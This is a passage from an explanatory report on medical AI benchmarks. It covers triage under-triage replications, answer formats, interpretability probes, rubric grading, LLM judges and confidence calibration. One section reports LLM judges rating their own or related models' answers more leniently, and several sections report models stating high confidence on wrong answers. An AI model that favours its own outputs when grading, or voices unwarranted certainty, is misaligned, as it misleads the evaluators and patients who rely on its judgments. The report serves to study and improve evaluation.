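It is even harder to say what the replication means for the original 51.6%. Study 2 used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which nobody played down the symptoms and the patient had no trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this 25%, not the 51.6%, is the figure to compare with their 17%.

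This is the closest match, but it makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was across all variants. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma vignette, all but the reference variant. Its five DKA errors also came from other variants, so the replication never tested the prompts on which ChatGPT Health got DKA wrong despite being given the test results.

Leaving out the other variants could hide failures in other models too. In Study 1, the team ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models, using the exact original prompts. GPT-5.2 advised emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 responses when nobody played down the symptoms, but in only 3 of 16 when a friend or relative did. Its under-triage rate on these prompts was 50%, close to the original headline figure. The answer format can't explain the drop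 from 13 to 3, because the model had to choose a letter in both cases.

The replication tests Ramaswamy and colleagues' suggestion that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete and less organised information than a vignette does. In the forced-letter format, patient-style wording slightly raised overall accuracy and increased emergency under-triage only from 17% to 21%, so informal language alone doesn't seem to do much harm. But the rewritten vignettes kept every fact, and real patients may leave out an important one.

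Neither team let the models ask a question and get an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment and suggest writing the patient's answers in advance so that every model gets the same information. Such an experiment would directly test OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) avoided the need for questions by requiring each message to contain all the facts needed to choose a level from A to D. The chatbots still under-triaged emergencies 23 times, each time reporting high confidence, so missing information isn't the only cause of these errors.

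### Where the effect appears inside a model

Requiring a model to answer with a letter could change how it interprets the case or how it turns that interpretation into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect inside Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. These are much weaker than the models in the replication, so the findings may not apply to the stronger ones.

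The study used the same 60 vignettes in a two-by-two design, with structured or patient-style wording and a forced letter or free text. The effect again depended on the model. These are the results for patient-style wording:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | Forced letter, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 72.8% |

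Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, although the difference for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. The pattern was the same with the structured wording, but the gaps were smaller.

The last column comes from a test of option order. The team tried all 23 other ways of assigning letters to the options, so "go to the emergency room now" might be A, B or C instead of D. This raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by almost 15 points, nearly to its free-text level, even though the patient's message and the advice in the options stayed the same.

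With the original order, most of the model's extra errors in the forced-letter format came from choosing B when the answer was C. After the options were shuffled, it usually chose the same option under its new letter, so a tendency to choose the letter B doesn't explain those errors. The researchers conclude that the original layout interacted badly with the model's tendency to choose certain advice. Shuffling slightly lowered the scores of the other two models, so the order of the options doesn't explain why they did better with letters.

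To look inside the models, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. Their probes tried to tell whether a vignette's key included emergency care. The scores below show how often a probe would rank a random emergency case above a random non-emergency case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | While reading the case (letter / free text) | Just before answering (letter / free text) |
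|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

Using probes, the researchers could read the urgency of a case almost perfectly from the models' activity while the models processed it. The signal was weaker just before the model chose its letter, clearly so in the two larger models. The researchers take this as support for the idea that the format mainly affects how a model turns its interpretation into an answer.

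The matching scores in the middle column are weak evidence for this because they were almost guaranteed. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the case, so the instructions couldn't have affected how the models represented the case. The informative finding is that the probes could detect urgency at all. A stronger test would put the instructions before the case and check whether the probes still worked equally well.

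The weaker signal before the answer also appeared in both formats, so it can't by itself explain why their results differ. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's performance fell to chance, but the model still chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time. The model must have been using information about the case that the probe couldn't detect at that point.

Sparse autoencoders gave more specific evidence about the forced letter. They break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and some features correspond to recognisable topics. The team identified three features in each model that responded to medical text. These were active while the model read the case but inactive just before it chose a letter. In the Gemma models, features that responded mainly to the answer scaffold accounted for more than 91% of the measurable direct influence on the letter.

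These features detect medical text in general, not urgency, so their inactivity doesn't mean that the model had lost the information about the patient. Results from a tool that translates internal activity into words support this reading. In all 60 cases, the tool's output just before Gemma 3 12B chose a letter was mainly about a quiz with lettered answers, but still partly medical.

The team then tried to change Gemma 3 4B's answers by intervening on its features. If the features most closely tied to the format caused the errors, suppressing them should have changed many of its answers. Removing the top three, or pushing the model's activity away from the forced-letter pattern, changed at most 2 of the 60 answers. Both changes were from C to B in cases where either was acceptable. The interventions were small compared with the model's overall activity, so a stronger one might have worked.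 The study found internal signals that accompany the forced-letter format, but it has not yet found the mechanism that makes a model choose a different answer.

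## Does free-text grading solve the problem?

Free-text grading solves only part of the problem. If a test credits only one named diagnosis, a justified "not yet known" still gets no credit, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than asking for a blood test, as it does under multiple choice. Whether free-text grading encourages guessing depends on how the grader treats an uncertain answer.

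Free-text answers can express uncertainty without getting credit for it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek R1 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in January and February 2026 on 162 vignettes, first with up to ten options and then with none. In the free-text version, the models were asked for a diagnosis and a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the case. But clinicians marked an answer right only if the diagnosis matched the key or was a clear synonym, so the differential apparently didn't count toward the score.

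### Three ways to mark one answer

Take the woman with chest pain from the first section, whose keyed diagnosis is viral pleurisy, and two invented replies:

- Confident reply: "This is viral pleurisy. She should rest and take ibuprofen."
- Open reply: "This could be a blood clot in the lung or viral pleurisy, and I can't tell which yet. She should see a doctor today for a blood test and a chest X-ray. Is either calf swollen?"

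A grader who matches each reply to one reference diagnosis would give the confident reply 1 point. The open reply would probably get 0, because it doesn't settle on pleurisy.

A grader who scores ranked lists might give 1 point for the right diagnosis in first place, half a point in second and a third of a point in third. The confident reply still gets 1, and the open reply gets 0.5. This penalizes uncertainty less, but the half point is for listing pleurisy, and mentioning the clot earns nothing. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. A model that puts two diseases at 90% and 5% writes the same list as one that puts them at 35% and 30%. Adding a disease at the bottom never lowers the score, so the best strategy is to write a very long list.

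A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. Here is an invented one for this case:

| Criterion | Points | Confident reply | Open reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names viral pleurisy as a likely cause | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions a blood clot as a possible cause | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks about signs of a clot or risk factors for one | 4 | 0 | 4 |
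| Explains when to call an ambulance | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Presents one diagnosis as certain | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 22 |

The open reply now scores much higher because of the points in the second column, but another doctor might have chosen different ones. A rubric can credit hedging and questions, but someone has to decide in advance how many points they are worth in each case.

### HealthBench

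OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that the model replies to the user's last message, and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against each criterion that physicians wrote for that conversation. The score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible.

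*HealthBench* has 48,562 unique criteria across seven themes. Two are responding under uncertainty and context-seeking, which means asking for missing information. The others are emergency referrals, global health, health data tasks, response depth and adapting to the user's expertise.

One conversation is about a neighbour who is breathing but unresponsive on the floor. According to TechRound, one requirement is that the reply tell the caller to dial the emergency number. Writing criteria for each conversation lets physicians reward a firm instruction here, where hedging would be wrong, and a question in another case.

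However, HealthBench stops after the model's reply. A model can earn points for asking about a swollen calf, but nobody answers, so the test doesn't measure whether it would have used the answer well. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but that in 2025 they were still unreliable at seeking context and their worst-case performance was a third lower.

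Rubrics also reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now adjusts for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and gives shorter replies a matching bonus. These are the scores after a correction on 22 September 2026:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
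| HealthBench, unadjusted | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Adjusting for length reverses the ranking on the main test, where GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. A caveat may earn a hedging model points by meeting a criterion, but the added length counts against it.

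OpenAI thinks that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. This successor, released in April 2026, covers clinicians' use of AI for consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, that GPT-5.4 does the marking, and that at least three physicians reviewed every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models.

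At launch, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, ran the Claude models itself and used its own model as the judge, so small leads over competitors are somewhat suspect. The totals also don't show how many points came from handling uncertainty. A model could raise its total by writing better documentation while still asking too few questions.

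### The list and the final answer

A Mass General Brigham study in *JAMA Network Open* (April 2026) scored the differential diagnosis and the final diagnosis separately. Between January and December 2025, the researchers gave 29 standard cases in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. Medical students scored the output at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

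According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but every model also failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. A test that graded only the final diagnosis would have missed the second result. The researchers conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". If that is right, they do so even without a list of options to choose from.

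The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because a differential has more ways to go wrong than a single diagnosis. Suppose a good differential contains five diseases and a model lists each with 80% probability, independently of the others. It would list all five only 33% of the time, so a grader who required the full list would fail it 67% of the time. Omitting a disease is a different fault from settling on one too early. The researchers also switched off web search and reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

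### Making the model ask

In the Mass General Brigham study, new information arrived whether or not the model wanted it. Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark makes the model request it. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case runs as follows:

1. The model reads a brief description of the patient.
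2. It asks a question, orders a test or gives a final diagnosis.
3. If it asked for something, a second model with access to the full case supplies only that finding, and the cost of any test goes on a running bill.
4. The cycle repeats until the model commits to a diagnosis, which an LLM judge compares with the published one.

OpenAI's o3 got 79% of the cases right on its own, at an average cost of $7,850 per patient. With Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has the model simulate a panel of doctors who challenge each other and track costs, o3 got 80% right at $2,396 per patient. Twenty-one physicians averaged 20% at $2,963, but they worked without search engines, colleagues or reference books, on cases that would normally go to specialists.

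This design measures how well a model gathers information, which HealthBench can't, because a model that asks poor questions ends up without the facts it needs. The bill also discourages ordering every test available. But each case still ends in one diagnosis, marked right or wrong, so a model can't finish by explaining that two diseases remain possible. And since every patient had an unusual disease, the benchmark can't penalise a model that would order a scan for everyone with a strained muscle.

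By May 2026 the benchmark suite from Warner and colleagues included two tests with several rounds of interaction, AgentClinic and MedR-Bench. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that such tests should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. A sensible investigation that ends without an answer would then get credit, but the grader would have far more to judge.

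### How reliable are LLM judges?

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared nine LLM judges with ten physicians. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use, each with one missing word or phrase. Five models filled in the blanks on 3,800 cards. The physicians and the judges then rated each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

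On the 200 cards that all ten physicians rated, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average. But raw agreement can be high by chance. The physicians accepted only 13.6% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, and two people who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61.

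The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did almost as well as a physician:

| Rater | Same verdict as the physicians' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician (against the other nine) | 88.3% | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.616 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.327 |

The choice of judge mattered more than combining judges. The best panel of five, deciding by majority vote, had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

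Philipp and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured their own answers or those of related models. Five of the judges had written some of the answers, and four of those five accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons between related models, the judge also accepted the related model's answers more often, by 4 to 12 points. These gaps are large enough to change a ranking, since the top two of the five answering models were only 9 points apart.

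Some of this apparent favouritism may be leniency towards all models. The calculation compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, but doesn't adjust for how lenient that judge is overall. A judge that accepts too many answers from all models would inflate scores but might not change the ranking. Either way, a benchmark team should avoid using a judge from the same family as a model it is testing, which is hard when comparing models from every major developer.

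The most relevant result is that most LLM judges abstained much less often than physicians. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on at most 0.51% overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority on about one answer in eight but never flagged a doubt. Physicians were supposed to abstain when a question fell outside their expertise, and a model with broad knowledge may have less need to. Still, given how often it disagreed, a benchmark designed to catch overconfidence may be using an overconfident grader. The judges in this study were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones might behave differently.

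### Answer matching

Grading is easier when it only requires comparing two answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this "answer matching" in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model answers a question without seeing the options, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the reference answer. For example, the second model only has to check whether "inflammation of the lining of the lung" means pleurisy, not whether it is the right diagnosis.

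The researchers had people grade free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two demanding general benchmarks, and compared their grades with those from several automatic methods. Recent models that were given a reference answer, including small models, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results and model graders without a reference answer agreed with the human graders much less.

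Small models may be less reliable judges on medical questions. The two smallest judges in the German study had by far the lowest kappas, although they had to assess completeness and safety as well as meaning. But Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge had a task very close to answer matching, and it performed well when a veterinarian checked a sample of its verdicts.

Answer matching therefore looks like a good replacement for multiple choice when a question has one right answer that a person could write without seeing the options. But when the reference answer is a diagnosis, it marks a justified "not yet known" as wrong. Researchers could make "more information needed" the reference answer for some cases, but they would need doctors to agree on which ones.

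### Selecting more than one option

Multiple-response questions are a compromise. The model still sees a list but selects every option that applies, and software can mark the result. In the chest pain case, the question could be "Which of these diagnoses still need to be ruled out?", and a model could select both pleurisy and the clot.

*Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions* (Ran, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ten years of China's entrance exam for postgraduate clinical medicine, in Chinese and English. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Doubao Seed-2.1-pro. They answered 96.75% of the single-answer questions correctly, but 84.23% of the multiple-response ones.

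Most of that fall could arise because each multiple-response question required four correct judgments, one per option. The models misjudged 4.5% of options overall. If those errors were independent, a model would get all four right 83% of the time, almost exactly the observed score. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that models are poor at treating several answers as possible.

Models wrongly selected 6.7% of the incorrect options but left out only 3.6% of the correct ones. So when a question allows several answers, these models tend to include too much rather than settle on one answer too soon. This may partly reflect the exam, where an average of 2.8 of the 4 options were correct, so a model trained on similar questions might have learned to select more of them.

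Multiple-response marking also brings back the problem of deciding which options are true enough to mark, which led the National Board of Medical Examiners to avoid such questions. Two doctors could reasonably disagree about how unlikely a clot must be before it no longer needs ruling out. Scoring each option separately would at least keep a model from losing all credit for a question over one disputed option. It would also let researchers penalise missing a clot more than unnecessarily including a strained muscle.

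### What each format costs

| Format | Money | Reproducibility | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-response questions | Almost nothing to mark | Same answers always get the same marks | Whether an option is true enough to select |
| One reference diagnosis | One short comparison per answer | Good if the judge stays the same | Synonyms, vague answers, replies that name two diseases |
| Ranked list | A comparison for each disease listed | Good if the judge stays the same | How much credit second or tenth place deserves |
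| Rubric | Physicians to write criteria, then a verdict on each one | Depends on the judge and any length adjustment | How many points a caveat or question is worth |
| Staged case | Many model calls per patient | Also depends on the model that supplies the findings | Whether a question or test was worthwhile |

The largest expense is usually physicians' time. The ten physicians in the German study provided about 53,000 ratings for only five models. Every new model produces new answers, so without an LLM judge, physicians would have to grade each model from scratch. An LLM judge costs money too. HealthBench requires at least 48,562 verdicts for each model tested, and Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini as their judge because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive.

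That substitution saves money but makes scores harder to compare, because a team using GPT-5 mini is not running quite the same test as OpenAI. A better judge can also change the scores. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer judges could correct poor reference answers, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem. The corrections may be right, but two teams using the same answer key with different judges can then get different scores.

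Changing the format can also change which model ranks highest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on Warner and colleagues' benchmarks with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places on the open-ended benchmarks, where GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on almost every test. GPT-5 mini might have scored related models too highly, or the two GPT models might be better at open-ended tasks, which differ from the checkable ones in much more than format.

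Disputed marks are common even when the question is short. For the German flashcards initially graded by two physicians each, 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%) had no majority verdict at first. A third physician's ratings settled 2,537 of these but created 120 new ties, leaving 353 answers without a verdict. Longer advice gives graders more to disagree about, as did the conditional triage replies in the previous section, which judges had to convert into letters. Multiple choice avoids many of these disputes during marking, partly because question writers have already removed the cases on which experts disagree.

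## How can a benchmark test a model's confidence?

A benchmark can test a model's confidence by collecting a probability with every answer and comparing those probabilities with the results. It needs to check both calibration and whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. In most medical studies so far, models have stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong. On exam questions, the probabilities they assign to the answer letters distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does, but in a study of hospital patients those probabilities did no better than chance.

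### Three measures

Suppose a model gives each answer with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

> Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some papers add up the squared gaps for every option, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

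Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

> ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

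> AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Suppose two models each get 7 of 10 cases right. The first outputs 95% confidence every time. Each right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to its total squared error and each wrong answer adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so its Brier score is 2.725 ÷ 10, or 0.2725. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. The second outputs 70% every time. Its right answers add 0.09 each and its wrong ones 0.49 each, which gives a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.

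The table adds a third model with the same accuracy and more varied confidence:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 40% on the three wrong ones | 0.055 | 0.19 | 1 |

The model that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on these cases, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. The model with varied confidence has a much worse ECE, yet a doctor who checked only its 40% answers would catch every error. It ranks first on the Brier score because that score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

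Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models in November 2026, and one behaved very much like the 70% model. That model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, got 30.8% of 4,927 Arabic medical questions right with an average confidence of 61.8%. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which flattens the model's probabilities by dividing its raw scores for the options by a single number. This cut its ECE from 0.308 to 0.042, which looks excellent.

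But its AUROC was only 0.58. After scaling, nearly all its answers had a confidence of around 27% or 33%, so the model was well calibrated mainly because it was always unsure and usually wrong. Keeping only its most confident 20% of answers lowered its error rate from 69.2% to 54.3%. On English questions, the same step lowered the error rate of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 43.9% to 9.8%.

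### Where the figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading the probability it assigns to its answer, or repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot, and the user can read the result. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and may write "95%" because people often write that. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 11 percentage points below its accuracy in one study described below and 12.5 points above it in another.

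Token probability is the probability that a model gives to a particular next token, such as the letter C. A benchmark can use it to measure confidence without an extra prompt, but some developers don't make it available, and it is hard to use when the answer is a paragraph. A reasoning model may also reach an answer long before it writes the letter, in which case the letter's probability is a poor measure of the model's earlier uncertainty.

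A model's confidence can be misread even when each answer is a single letter. On Arabic questions, Jais put much of its probability on Arabic letters instead of A, B, C and D. When Mariya counted both alphabets, the model's predicted option changed on 35% of the questions. Qwen was overconfident. It gave more than 99% probability to its chosen option on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right.

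Agreement between repeated answers can also measure confidence in free text, if something can judge whether two answers mean the same thing. If a model answers "viral pleurisy" nine times out of ten, its confidence is 90%. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as the models in Kim and colleagues' study often did. The result also depends on how much randomness the developer allows, since a model with none will nearly always give the same answer. Asking each question dozens of times is also slow and expensive.

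A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probability for the same answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two after removing the right option from each question. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while token probability averaged 65.7%.

### Results on medical exam questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The model answered, and a second prompt then asked it to rate that answer from 0 to 100. The study came out in June 2026, but its models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026:

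| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Range for average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 85–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 81–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 83–95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 80–98% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 73–98% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 75–94% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because a model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE.)

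Boie and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 as overconfident. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was close to 100%, so it would have reported near-certainty for almost every answer, including the one in ten that it got wrong.

The small differences in this table mean little because the researchers calculated ECE separately for each specialty, using only 100 questions each. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would still show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if all its answers fell in one bin, and more if they were spread over several. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore probably noise, but GPT-4o's ECE of 0.127 is too large to be explained that way.

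Calibration also varied by specialty. Average expected calibration error was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty, and errors in the answer key would look like overconfidence.

They also write that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. That doesn't follow, because an underconfident model can have the same ECE. For example, a model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10.

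*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, using 655 exam questions, each in three wordings. On average, the models were 76.1% confident when right and 74.4% when wrong. GPT-4o's figures were 64.4% and 59.0%. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

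Omar and colleagues found that GPT-4o was underconfident, with 73.8% accuracy and an average confidence of 63%. On 500 MedMCQA questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found 78.4% accuracy and 90.9% confidence. The two studies used different questions, but they also asked for confidence in different ways. Omar and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options, adding up to 100%, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for one figure. Dividing up 100% probably makes a model give the alternatives more weight.

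Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability for nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions in 2024. All nine typically claimed at least 90% confidence. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
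| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability did better for every model. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. But that cut-off rounds to 100%, so a user would have to distinguish between probabilities that are both almost 100%.

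The difference looks much smaller in the Brier scores. GPT-4o scored 0.10 with its stated confidence and 0.09 with its token probabilities. It got 89% of the questions right, so stating 89% confidence every time would also have scored about 0.10. ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings in the triage study were also uninformative.

Newer models may state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), a general benchmark, scores the confidence models state on multiple-choice questions. Two leading models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but a single tester is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

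### A set of answers instead of one

A benchmark can also let a model keep several diagnoses open. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works like this:

1. Researchers take some questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and record the probability that the model gave to each right answer.
2. They subtract each probability from 1. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
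3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. With *m* questions, the threshold is the score in position (*m* + 1) × the chosen rate, rounded up.
4. For a new question, they score every option in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the calibration set has nine questions, and the model assigned the right answers probabilities of 92%, 85%, 80%, 74%, 66%, 55%, 41%, 22% and 8%. Each question's score is one minus that probability. For a coverage rate of 80%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.78. An option therefore needs a probability of at least 22% to be included in the prediction set.

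For the woman with chest pain, the model assigns a probability of 50% to pleurisy, 28% to a blood clot, 12% to pneumonia and 10% to a strained muscle. The set contains pleurisy and the clot, the two diagnoses that a doctor would keep in mind.

For a rate of 90%, the threshold moves to the ninth score, 0.92, and the set includes any option with a probability of at least 8%. All four options qualify, so the set must include the right answer if it is listed, but it doesn't narrow the choice.

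The method works because the right answer to a new question also gets a score. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This assumption is called exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information. Setting the threshold on exam questions and then using it on real patients breaks the assumption.

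The guarantee also holds only on average. It doesn't promise 80% for each specialty or each patient.

Mariya tested both points on the two small models. The share of sets that contained the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the chosen rate in all 24 combinations of model, language, rate and type of probability. But when the chosen rate was 90%, Qwen's sets for English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the 4 options after temperature scaling, and Jais's contained 3.4. More than half of Jais's sets contained all 4 options.

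When Qwen's prediction set contained only one option, that option was correct 86.7% of the time, below the 90% that a user might expect. For English questions, the rate ranged from 81% to 96% across subjects. Conformal prediction shows how weak a model is, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

*Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) applied the method to medical exams. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which introduces the MedAbstain benchmark, uses it with a 90% target.

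### Probabilities for real patients

Real patients with the same findings can have different diseases, unlike patients in exam questions, so a doctor needs to know what share of similar patients have each disease. That share, estimated before a test is done, is the pre-test probability. A 20% chance of pneumonia calls for different decisions than a 90% chance, even if pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis in both cases.

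Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether language models can estimate the pre-test probability of a diagnosis. They concluded in their subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". They converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients at a US hospital into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B about sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure. Doctors had determined the true diagnoses by reviewing the records.

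Token probabilities and stated percentages both had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The token probabilities for "yes" were all between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient's results.

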